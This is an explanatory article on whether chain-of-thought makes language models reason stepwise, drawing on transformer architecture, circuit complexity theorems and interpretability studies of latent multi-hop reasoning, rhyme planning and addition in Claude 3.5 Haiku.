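# Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Restrict Language Models to Stepwise Inference?

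## Tokens, forward passes and what stepwise can mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its core is a neural network, a very large web of simple arithmetic operations. Developers train the network by having it predict human writing word by word and slightly adjusting its numerical parameters after each guess. Since about 2024, the leading models have also written out their working, often at great length, before answering a hard question. This intermediate text is called the chain of thought.

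A language model writes its chain of thought one word at a time. This does not show that it reasons one small step at a time, or that it cannot see a problem in a new way all at once, as people occasionally do. These are three different claims that need different evidence, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the model generates text.

### How a model writes

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, a word or part of a word. The model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run of the input through all its layers. The model first turns every token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers that may be thousands long. Each layer then updates the vector at every position. The vector at one position in a given layer is called a hidden state.

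Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer layer has two parts. Attention heads bring information to each position from other positions. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* gives the example of a head that picks out the fourth and eighth words of a passage to help predict the tenth. A feedforward network then does most of the arithmetic, at all positions simultaneously. A layer can therefore process a thousand-token prompt in parallel, but the layers have to run in order because each needs the previous layer's output. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the number of layers in frontier models at around 100, which is a guess, since the companies mostly do not publish it.

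After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it to the text, and starts the next forward pass on the longer input. In ordinary use, the network can't predict a token until the software has added the previous one. During training the text already exists, so the network can predict the next token at every position in a passage at once.

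What carries over from one pass to the next? More than the token, as it happens. A new position can read the hidden states of earlier positions through attention, so information moves sideways along the text and upward through the layers. It cannot move back down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make this the central point: in a transformer, written text is the only route by which a result from a late layer can reach an early one. They also put a number on how lopsided a forward pass is. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, the longest chain of operations that must wait for one another is at most

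11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the input. Doubling the input doubles the positions that the model works on and adds 20 operations to a chain of more than eleven thousand. A forward pass is very wide and not very deep.

Some recent models depart from this scheme. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises all of them together, usually in 12 to 16 rounds. As Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, later words on the canvas can therefore influence earlier ones. They also note that most frontier systems are still autoregressive, meaning each token depends only on the tokens before it.

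OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly departs in another way, by running some layers several times within a forward pass. Kahn (2026), who describes this design in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, writes that such a loop produces no chain of thought in natural language. Sebastian Raschka, who writes explainers on model design, disagrees. He argues that reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token, just as extra ordinary layers would, and that the model can go on writing its chain of thought as before. His example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs a 22-layer stack twice and so behaves like a 44-layer one. Raschka seems right about the mechanics, at least for modest loops like this one, because a loop inside the forward pass still ends in a token. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues,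 2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Chains of thought, prompted and trained

In 2022 the usual way to give a model a task without retraining it was to put a few example questions with their answers in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the working to each example. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the working shows that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then got a new problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 when the examples had no working, but when they included it, the model wrote out the subtraction and the addition and answered 9.

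Eight such examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems. Small models did not benefit; they wrote fluent working that made no sense. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) identifies the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues as a forerunner. An even simpler method soon followed. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough on its own to prompt a chain of thought.

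Wei and colleagues also ran two controls that bear on why the method works. In one, the model wrote a dot for each character in the equation it needed, then gave its answer. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than answering with no chain of thought. For those models, the benefit depended on meaningful text that came before the answer.

A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, but a reasoning model is made by further training, usually by reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them (often just on whether the final answer is right), and the training makes the tokens of the high-scoring attempts more probable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as adding an incentive for the chain of thought to be useful on hard problems to the older incentive for it to resemble human writing. They judge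 that the newer incentive has so far shaped the text less than the older one, but expect that heavy scaling of reasoning training could change this.

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought in a scratchpad separate from its answer. According to Astral Codex Ten, this is because users do not want to read hundreds of pages of intermediate results, and because companies want to train the intermediate thinking separately from the finished reply. Sheffield and colleagues report that developers have been giving models more sequential computation through longer written reasoning rather than deeper networks. The depth of open models has grown only slowly.

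This difference in origin affects what one can infer from a trace, meaning one complete chain of thought for one question. A model that has just seen eight tidy solutions will tend to write a tidy solution, which is little evidence of what else it could do. Rewarding correct answers doesn't give the model a template to copy. If a trace from a reasoning model doubles back or drops one method for another, the model didn't copy that from an example in the prompt, though it may well have learned it from human writing, in which people often change their minds.

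### One question answered two ways

Answering a multi-hop question requires chaining two or more facts. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) gave models unfinished sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The answer is Yoko Ono, the spouse of John Lennon, and neither name appears in the prompt.

When a model answers directly, it must produce the first token of its answer in the first forward pass, which processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, layer by layer. To find out what the hidden states encoded during this pass, the researchers copied them into a second prompt that asks the model to describe whatever is at that position. From early layers at the position of "Imagine", they could often recover John Lennon. Attention then moved the information to the last position in the prompt, where Yoko Ono could be decoded from later layers. In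 Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, Lennon first appeared at about layer 8 on average and Ono at about layer 17.

Even here, part of the computation is serial, because the model does two lookups, the second in a later layer than the first. Within each layer, it processes all the positions in parallel. The evidence is good but incomplete. In that model, the method recovered the intermediate name in only about half of the correctly answered cases. This may reflect the limits of the method, or it may mean that the model sometimes reaches the answer in another way.

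The failures are informative too. Biran and colleagues collected cases in which a model answered each fact correctly on its own and still got the combined question wrong. Their explanation is that the first lookup finished too late, at a height where the remaining layers no longer held the second fact. To test it they took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer, and let the pass continue. For some choice of layers this repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. (They tried many pairs of layers and counted a success if any pair worked, so this is a diagnosis and not yet a usable fix.)

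If the model instead writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon. The spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono," it needs well over a dozen forward passes. These must run one after another because each needs the token that the last one produced. Within each pass, the work across attention heads and vector entries is as parallel as before. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, it enters at the bottom layer, so the second lookup can use every layer. The researchers gave the second lookup the same advantage by moving a hidden state.

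However, the written version does not show that the model found the two names in that order. A single forward pass can sometimes do both lookups, so the hidden states may already encode Yoko Ono when the model writes "John".

### Three meanings of stepwise

*Stepwise output* means that the text appears one token at a time. Autoregressive models, including looped ones, produce stepwise output because they generate text in a loop that draws a token and appends it, so no experiment is needed to establish this. DiffusionGemma's output is not stepwise within each canvas. We can't infer what happens inside a forward pass from stepwise output alone.

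*Stepwise computation* is the claim that each inference the model makes corresponds to one written step. If this is true, accuracy should collapse when the model has to answer without the steps, changing one written step should change whatever depends on it, and the hidden states should show no sign of a result before the text states it. Some observations fit the claim. For example, *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on model internals, describes attention heads that look back at the token "Step 4" in order to write "Step 5", using the text as a kind of external memory. Any inference that demonstrably happens without being written would count against the claim, and the Lennon example looks like one.

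However, a correct direct answer can come from a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She is American and the 1984 games were in Los Angeles, so a model that merely associates her with the United States can answer correctly without retrieving the year. Biran and colleagues tried to screen out such cases by dropping questions the model could answer from an incomplete prompt, for instance if it said "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of Imagine is". Inventing the facts is a cleaner remedy, because the model can't have learned a link between the question and the answer from web pages. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models fine-tuned on made-up statements, such as that Kevin's favorite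 programming language is Python, which then often answered correctly when asked who created Kevin's favorite programming language.

The claim that every inference is stepwise is therefore already doubtful. A weaker claim remains plausible, that a model can complete short chains of inference within a single forward pass but has to work through sufficiently long ones in the text it generates. The limited depth of the forward pass supports this weaker claim, and theorists have proved similar results.

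*Stepwise approach* is the claim that the model can only advance by small moves from what it has already written and cannot abruptly recast the problem. Neither of the other two settles whether this is true. The model samples each token from the whole vocabulary, so nothing in the loop rules out a next sentence that drops the current method and starts a different one. But an autoregressive model cannot erase the abandoned attempt, which stays in the input to every later pass and might well pull the model back toward the old method.

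Evidence for this third claim would be that models do worse on problems that need a new representation than on equally hard routine problems, and that they keep extending a failing method in their traces. A reasoning shift, where the model drops one strategy for another, would be evidence against the claim if it led to the solution. The word "wait" in a trace is not enough to show such a shift, since a model can write it and carry on as before. A better test is to cut the trace just before and just after the shift, let the model finish each version many times, and compare how often it succeeds. Even a large jump in success would not show whether the new idea formed at that point or had built up in the hidden states over many earlier passes.

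### Insight, and what ordered text leaves open

In psychology, insight means solving a problem through an abrupt change in how the solver represents it, often after an impasse. A quick or surprising answer counts as insight only if it comes from such a change.

It is hard to tell from a written solution how its writer found it. In one standard puzzle, two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the task is to decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. They cannot, because each domino covers one black and one white square, and the two missing corners have the same color. This proof reads the same whether its writer noticed the colors suddenly, arrived at them after working through smaller boards, or remembered it from a book. A language model could plausibly have remembered it, since the puzzle is famous and its solution appears many times in the training text.

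A chain of thought has the same limitation, even when every line of it is valid. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the text suggests how a model might have reached an answer, but they left a full account of the underlying computation as an open question. They read 50 chains of thought that had ended in correct answers and found that 48 were sound and two had reached the right number by coincidence. But a sound argument may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it does, and testing for faithfulness requires intervening on the text or examining the model's hidden states.

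## What written steps add to a model's computing power

A single forward pass can chain two facts, but it has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough problem should need more sequential steps than the layers can perform. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time, memory or hardware they require, makes this idea precise. Its theorems describe how these requirements grow with the length of the input, usually called n, and ignore constant factors.

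### What fits into one forward pass

Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are loop-free networks of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same depth can work simultaneously, so depth is the running time when hardware is unlimited.

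TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve at constant depth. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than some polynomial such as n² or n³. Each gate may have any number of inputs, and the circuit's depth stays the same however long the input is. TC0 includes multiplying and dividing whole numbers and sorting lists, as Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*.

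A transformer that answers directly stays within TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) sketch the usual proof in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The proof builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer, then joins the circuits layer by layer. The total depth is fixed because the number of layers is fixed. The circuits use MAJORITY gates for attention, which has to average up to n numbers.

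The proof assumes that the model stores each number in roughly log n bits, about enough to point to any position in the input. Real models use 16 or 32 bits regardless of input length. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a fixed number of bits, with rounding after each addition, confines the model to AC0, which is TC0 without the MAJORITY gates. No AC0 circuit can tell whether a long string of bits has an even number of 1s. Most theorists work with log n bits because a model with fewer can't spread its attention evenly over a long input.

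Three larger classes matter here. NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of n, so that doubling the input adds only a fixed number of levels. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with a working memory of about log n bits, enough for a few counters and pointers but not for a copy of the input. P contains everything that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The classes nest:

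AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P

Mathematicians have proved that AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, but not that any of the other classes differ. TC0 could turn out to equal P, though hardly anyone expects it. Most claims that direct answering cannot solve some problem therefore rest on a conjecture.

### How the power grows with the number of steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much computing power a transformer gains from writing a given number of tokens before it answers. In their theorems, a "step" is one token, so a sentence in a chain of thought counts as many steps.

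A logarithmic number of steps, on the order of 10 tokens for an input of 1,000, adds very little. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a model with this many steps still cannot solve any problem outside L. Li and colleagues lowered the limit to TC0, at least for numbers stored with a fixed decimal point. In their argument, a model that writes 10 tokens from a two-letter alphabet can produce only 1,024 different chains, so a circuit can examine all of them in parallel, find the one the model would have written, and output the answer that follows it. With a larger alphabet or a constant multiple of log n tokens, the number of chains is still polynomial. With 1,000 tokens, there are too many chains for a circuit to examine this way.

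A linear number of steps, one or a few for each input token, is enough to recognize every regular language. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize in one reading from left to right. In the proof, the model writes the machine's current state as a token. On the next forward pass, it takes that token as its latest input, uses attention to fetch the next symbol of the string, uses the feedforward network to look up the new state, and writes that state down. Linearly many steps also go beyond regular languages. They are enough for any problem that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves in time proportional to the input length n, but not for problems that take much more than n² time.

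With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. The proof has the transformer directly simulate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer has no tape, so for each step of the machine it writes one token recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction moved. To find the symbol at a given tape position, it adds up the past movements and attends to the most recent record made there. Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running a large transformer for polynomially many passes is probably impractical.

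The positive results assume an idealized architecture. Each attention head must divide its attention equally among the positions with the top score and ignore all others, whereas real attention gives every position some weight. A position may not attend to itself. Each layer must also pick out part of a hidden state before rescaling it, which standard layers can't quite do. The upper limits hold without these assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta also list a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can simulate any Turing machine if the chain can be arbitrarily long, so the proofs probably assume equal division of attention only for convenience.

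Li and colleagues reached a similar result with a transformer that writes the output of one circuit gate per token, so T steps are enough to evaluate a circuit of T gates. Their construction uses a fixed number of bits per number but allows a different network for each input length. They explain the gain in a way that fits the account of forward passes above. Writing a token returns an intermediate result to the bottom layer, which resets its depth to zero.

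### Tracking a sequence of swaps

Suppose a red, a green and a blue ball lie in a row, someone makes a series of swaps, and the question is whether every ball ends up where it began. A model that may write steps can record the arrangement after each swap:

| Places swapped | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | red, green, blue |
| first and second | green, red, blue |
| second and third | green, blue, red |
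| first and second | blue, green, red |
| first and third | red, green, blue |

Every ball is back where it started. Each row depends only on the row above it and the next swap, so the work per row is the same however long the list is. The procedure is a machine with six states, one for each order of the three balls, and a number of steps proportional to the number of swaps is enough to run it.

With three balls, a model doesn't need the intermediate rows. If 0 stands for swapping the first two places, 1 for the outer two and 2 for the last two, the list above becomes 0, 2, 0, 1. Subtracting the numbers in odd positions in the list and adding those in even positions gives −0 + 2 − 0 + 1 = 3. The balls are back in their original order exactly when the number of swaps is even and this total is divisible by 3. A model can compute each swap's contribution in parallel and add them up with attention,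 so the problem is in TC0.

With five balls, no such formula is known. In 1986 David Barrington proved that tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five or more objects is NC1-complete, meaning that the problem is in NC1 and that simple circuits can translate every other problem in NC1 into it. His construction represents logical operations as sequences of rearrangements. To compute "x and y", it uses two rearrangements, a and b, whose order matters. It does a if x is true, does b if y is true, undoes a if x is true, and then undoes b if y is true. The balls return to their original order unless x and y are both true, so their final order gives the value of "x and y".

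Nesting this trick, with the leftover rearrangements as the new a and b, computes more complicated formulas. With three balls, the leftovers are rotations, whose order doesn't matter, so the trick fails at the second level. With four balls, it lasts slightly longer. With five, some choices of a and b leave a rearrangement of the same kind as a and b, so the nesting can go on forever. Each level makes the list about four times as long, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a list of polynomial length.

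*Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that tracking identical objects in a video is NC1-complete even when only neighbors swap places. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) translates the problem into chess, showing that following a game from a list of moves is NC1-complete too. Because the problem takes such different forms, rearrangements are a natural test case for state tracking as a whole, according to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025).

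If TC0 and NC1 differ, as most theorists believe, any given transformer that answers directly must fail on some sufficiently long list of swaps among five objects. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of this task. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote out the running arrangements could solve it.

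They also checked whether the extra information in the training examples explained the gain. They trained a model to predict each running arrangement at the matching position in the input, but it could not read its predictions back. It received the same information in training as the model with a chain of thought but did much worse, most clearly when it had few layers. This is good evidence that feeding results back matters, at least for small networks.

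A model answering directly need not process the swaps in order. It could combine the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, then keep combining the results in pairs until one remains. Ten rounds handle 1,024 swaps, so a 40-layer model that used four layers per round would have enough depth, if training had given it suitable weights. Lack of depth is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation when a large model loses track after a few dozen swaps.

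### Large steps, blank steps and no steps

The theorems do not require the steps to be small, although they are often read as a case for small steps. One forward pass can do a lot of parallel computation before it produces a token. With five balls in a row, there are four possible swaps of neighbors, and so 1,024 possible sequences of five swaps. A network that had stored the result of each sequence could write the arrangement after every fifth swap instead of after every swap. In principle, a single pass could also multiply two long numbers, which takes a person a page of working. A line in a chain of thought may therefore be the result of a long computation that does not appear in the text.

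The text must contain enough for the model to produce the answer in one last pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) makes this precise. Because that pass is shallow, some shallow circuit must be able to get the answer from the question and the finished chain alone, at least as often as the model does. If a problem is too deep for one pass, the serial work has to happen while the model is writing the chain. This gives some support for stepwise computation, but only for the chain as a whole. Each inference need not have its own line, and a person may not be able to read the result off the page.

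*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) examines whether a model can get the same benefit from meaningless extra tokens, by studying transformers that receive a block of blank tokens after the question. The model can process all the blanks in parallel because it doesn't have to generate them. In the proof, each blank checks one combination of positions. For example, if the question is whether any two tokens in a 100-token input stand in some relation, 10,000 blanks can check one ordered pair each, and attention can collect the results.

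With polynomially many blanks, idealized transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Blanks make the computation wider but not deeper, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, these models cannot track five balls unless they also repeat some of their layers, which adds depth. Li and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why rows of dots did not help the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2022. That explanation seems right for problems that need depth, but it does not rule out a benefit from dots on problems that need width. Attempts to get that benefit from trained models have had mixed results.

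Allowing a model to write steps also doesn't reduce what it can compute. In the definitions that Li and colleagues use, any problem that transformers can solve with few steps is also among those they can solve with more. A model allowed to write a thousand steps can still write a few large ones, or none, since weights exist that make it end its chain at once and answer exactly as it would have without the option.

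The theory implies that writing out steps doesn't reduce what a transformer could compute. If a model reasons worse or more rigidly when it writes, the cause must therefore be its training or the influence of the text it has already written, including any mistakes. Training may have produced a model that always writes steps, and always in a certain way.

Writing a chain of thought can also lower a model's score. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compares answers with and without a chain on standard benchmarks. One loss remained after a correction to how answers were extracted from the output: a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 28.7 percentage points lower on HumanEval, a programming test, when it wrote a chain of thought. The authors had classed that benchmark among the problems that need more than TC0, so a chain should have helped if depth were all that mattered.

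### What training finds

These theorems are all about expressive power, meaning whether weights with a certain ability exist. An upper limit applies to every model, because training cannot find weights that don't exist. The positive results are weaker, because training may not find the weights that do. Merrill and Sabharwal stated in 2023 that they had not shown that a transformer can learn to use its steps well. Three years later, Kolaitis and Sengupta still described connecting such results with the behavior of trained models as a central challenge.

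The limits also concern tasks unlike ordinary prompts. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves one limit without relying on any unproven conjecture. In its task, the model must apply a series of functions, each to the result of the last. A transformer with as many layers as there are functions can do this only if its width grows polynomially with the input. Adding one more layer or a chain of thought makes the task exponentially easier.

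*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* gives the exact condition under which an L-layer model must fail:

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

Here H is the number of attention heads, d is the size of each head and p is the number of bits used to store each number. For a single layer, the exponent is 1/16. Even if H · d · p were only 1,000, a very small value, the condition would hold only for prompts of at least 10⁴⁸ tokens. With more layers, the prompts would have to be much longer still. The theorem is an achievement because earlier limits for models with several layers all depended on conjectures, but it can't explain why any existing model gets a question wrong.

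Some theorists have begun to study learning directly. Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the usual training method, can teach a one-layer transformer an NC1-complete tracking task if the model writes out the intermediate states. They believe this is the first such guarantee for a problem beyond TC0. How well the model handles problems longer than those it trained on depends on the task. After training on short sequences of rotations, where exactly one rotation leads from any state to any other, it could handle much longer sequences. With arbitrary rearrangements, where many different rearrangements move a given object to the same place, it could handle sequences only up to a constant multiple of the training length.

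To fix this, they trained the model on its own longer chains, which doubled the length it could handle at each stage. The transformer in the proof is tiny and the task is artificial, so the result is weak evidence about commercial reasoning models. It does show that a model can have enough steps available without having learned to use them at every length.

In *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, Yang, Li and Wipf (2025) studied models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. They proved that with worked steps, learning the whole task is only about as hard as learning its hardest step. One of their test cases is sparse parity, which means deciding whether a few particular positions in a string contain an odd number of 1s, without being told which positions. The learning method they analyze can't learn this in one step from any number of examples,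 but it can with suitable intermediate steps. So written steps can help even with a problem that a model could easily compute in a single pass, because learning to solve it that way is hard.

### Steps between facts that training kept apart

Written steps also help because of how training data is organized, which has little to do with depth. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) observe in *Why think step by step?* that people and language models mostly encounter related things together. Suppose a model trained on Wikipedia has to describe the climate of France's capital. Articles on countries name the capital, and articles on cities describe the climate, but an article on a country rarely describes the climate of its capital. If the model first writes that the capital is Paris, it splits the question into two that its training data covers.

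In terms of probability, a model that has rarely seen A and C together can go through an intermediate B:

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) · P(B | A)

This works if A gives no further information about C once B is known. Prystawski and colleagues proved that, for a simple chain of variables, going through the intermediate variables gives a less biased estimate than estimating directly. In their idealized model, a learner that has never seen two variables together can only guess uniformly between the possible values. Going through the intermediate variables gives a mixture of the uniform guess and the true probability, which is closer to the truth.

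They then trained small transformers from scratch on ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables that influenced one another. Each training example listed only a cluster of closely connected variables, and certain pairs never appeared together. When the models were asked directly about one of those pairs, their estimates mostly reflected how common the target value was overall. Generating irrelevant variables first did not help. When the models chose which variables to generate first, their estimates were much better, and nearly as good as when the researchers chose the best intermediate variables for them.

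Two comparisons support this explanation. Generating intermediate variables brought no substantial benefit when the training examples showed almost all the variables together. And direct answers were already almost perfect for strongly related pairs that had appeared together in the local data. The same ten-layer network could evidently represent such relationships, so its difficulty with the missing pairs probably came from the training data, not the number of layers. A model that answered directly also needed over three times as much training to match one that combined local data with intermediate steps, even though its own training data included the pairs missing from the local data.

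The experiment used simple variables, and Prystawski and colleagues caution that their findings apply best to models that write steps without worked examples to imitate. Still, the experiment bears on whether a model that reasons in small steps can reach new conclusions. Every link the models used was familiar from training, but they connected pairs of variables they had never seen together. When the researchers instead grouped weakly related variables, the models did not learn reliable links, and writing steps could not make up for that. Written steps can connect things that never appeared together in training if a chain of familiar links joins them. The experiment did not test whether a model can find a connection without such links, or invent an abstraction that creates one.

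## What models work out without writing it down

If every inference needed a written step, a model that answers directly should have no intermediate results in its hidden states. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this on the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They had it complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model might have identified the state and then its capital, or it might have gone straight from Dallas to Austin, since the two cities often appear together in text.

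### Tracing the route from Dallas to Austin

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce what Haiku's feedforward layers do. This second network has 30 million units, called features, and only a few are active at a time. Many features have an obvious topic. Some respond to Texas, and others become active when the next word should be a capital city. The researchers took one prompt at a time and calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the activity of later ones. They then dropped the weak connections and grouped related features by hand, which gave them a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.

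The diagram describes the substitute network, which only approximates Haiku. It also takes Haiku's attention patterns as given. To check a diagram, the researchers turned a group of features up or down in Haiku itself while it processed the prompt, and observed how the output changed.

In the Dallas diagram, one route ran from Dallas to Texas, then combined with the word "capital" to reach Austin. A parallel shortcut bypassed Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching sentence about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". That answer is hard to explain if the model had merely memorized that Dallas goes with Austin.

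So Haiku computed an intermediate result within a forward pass and used it without writing it down. One such case refutes the strict version of stepwise computation, but it doesn't show how common such cases are. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes.

### A rhyme and a sum

Two more of their examples show computation that differs from the written text in other ways. In the first, Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although Haiku writes one word at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. This suggests that it considered possible rhymes before starting the line, rather than looking for one only at the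 end.

These features affected the whole line. They helped make "like" probable, a word that leads naturally to a comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The same intervention at any other position had no effect. The researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the inserted word. After a first line about moonlight, for example, Haiku wrote of "the path of a lone white rabbit".

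They found features for a coming rhyme in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed the features in the other poems, or Haiku sometimes improvises. Where the features were present, a single forward pass had already narrowed down the ending, with two candidates active at once, and the words that followed led up to it. A reader couldn't tell from the text alone when that happened. But a rhyme at the end of the next line is a modest target, and the example isn't evidence that models decide the outcome of a long argument in advance.

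The second example is the sum 36 + 59. People learn to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens, but Haiku used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other used only the last digits and looked up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together the paths gave 95.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, including the carried 1. They traced the sum in that conversation too and found the same parallel paths. They argue that a model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process that need not produce the method it describes.

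Haiku also uses the digit lookup outside arithmetic problems. It used the lookup to predict the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because the year before the journal's founding ends in 9, and adding 36 gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers substituted the lookup for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. In the expression (4 + 5) * 3, Haiku computed the 9 as an intermediate result and then answered 27.

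### Four hops out of order

Biran and colleagues found that the first fact in a two-hop question usually becomes readable in an earlier layer than the second. One could generalize this into a rule that each hop has its own layers, with later hops in later layers. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on questions with up to four hops from the MQuAKE benchmark, using two fairly small open models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). For the main analysis, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly and for which it could also recall each separate fact.

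They read hidden states with the same second-prompt method as Biran and colleagues, at two positions: the end of the subject, which is the name that the chain starts from, and the end of the whole question. For each entity in the chain, they recorded the earliest layer from which they could read it. These are the averages for Llama 3, which has 32 layers:

| Hops | First intermediate entity, read at the subject | Final answer, read at the end of the question | Questions in which the answer came first |
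|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | layer 4.6 | layer 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | layer 4.1 | layer 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | layer 5.6 | layer 4.2 | 70% |

The last column covers only questions where both entities were readable at some layer. On four-hop questions, the final answer usually became readable before the first fact it supposedly depends on.

Liu and colleagues explain this by proposing that the model's early layers retrieve many things that fit the wording of the question, and attention in later layers picks out the answer. Suppose a question asks which continent an author's country of birth is in. By the end of the question, the model has processed the word "continent", and there are only a few continents. A likely answer could therefore be readable in very early layers, before the model has identified the author or the country.

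The result refutes the rule as a general description of how models answer multi-hop questions. It does not refute the Dallas experiment, in which changing the intermediate state changed the answer. It is also consistent with the two-hop result of Biran and colleagues, because the two-hop averages here are in the expected order. Being able to read an entity from a hidden state shows that the information is there, but the model may not be using it.

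To see which information the models used, Liu and colleagues corrupted hidden states at different positions and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, corrupting the early layers near the end of the question lowered it more than corrupting the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the same corruption lowered it much less than corrupting the subject did. GPT-J therefore seems to depend more on the early guess. But its four-hop averages, compared as in the table, are in the expected order, at layers 5.4 and 9.5, while Llama 3 has the clearest inversion and seems to rely less on the early guess. Probably an early guess and a slower chain of lookups run side by side, and Llama 3, the better model, mostly uses the chain.

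The measurement is also noisy. A hidden state from an early layer can make the second prompt produce a common name, such as a country, that matches the answer by chance. Liu and colleagues filtered out descriptions that had little to do with the question. The inversion remained in Llama 3, but one filter nearly eliminated the four-hop gap, leaving averages of 5.9 and 5.8.

### Where the chains break

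In the same dataset, models often fail to combine facts when they don't write out the steps. When Llama 3 could supply every separate fact, it correctly answered 59% of two-hop questions, 41% of three-hop questions and 41% of four-hop questions. The figures for GPT-J were 44%, 27% and 19%. A model that could reliably combine the facts would score close to 100% on all three types.

Even these scores may overstate the models' ability, since some correct answers come from shortcuts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* removes questions whose subject and answer might have occurred together in the training text. Pan and colleagues report that performance falls by nearly a factor of three when such shortcuts are unavailable. They also report that models doing arithmetic sometimes treat operations as if their order didn't matter. This shortcut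 works on problems with a fixed template, but accuracy collapses when researchers shuffle the premises.

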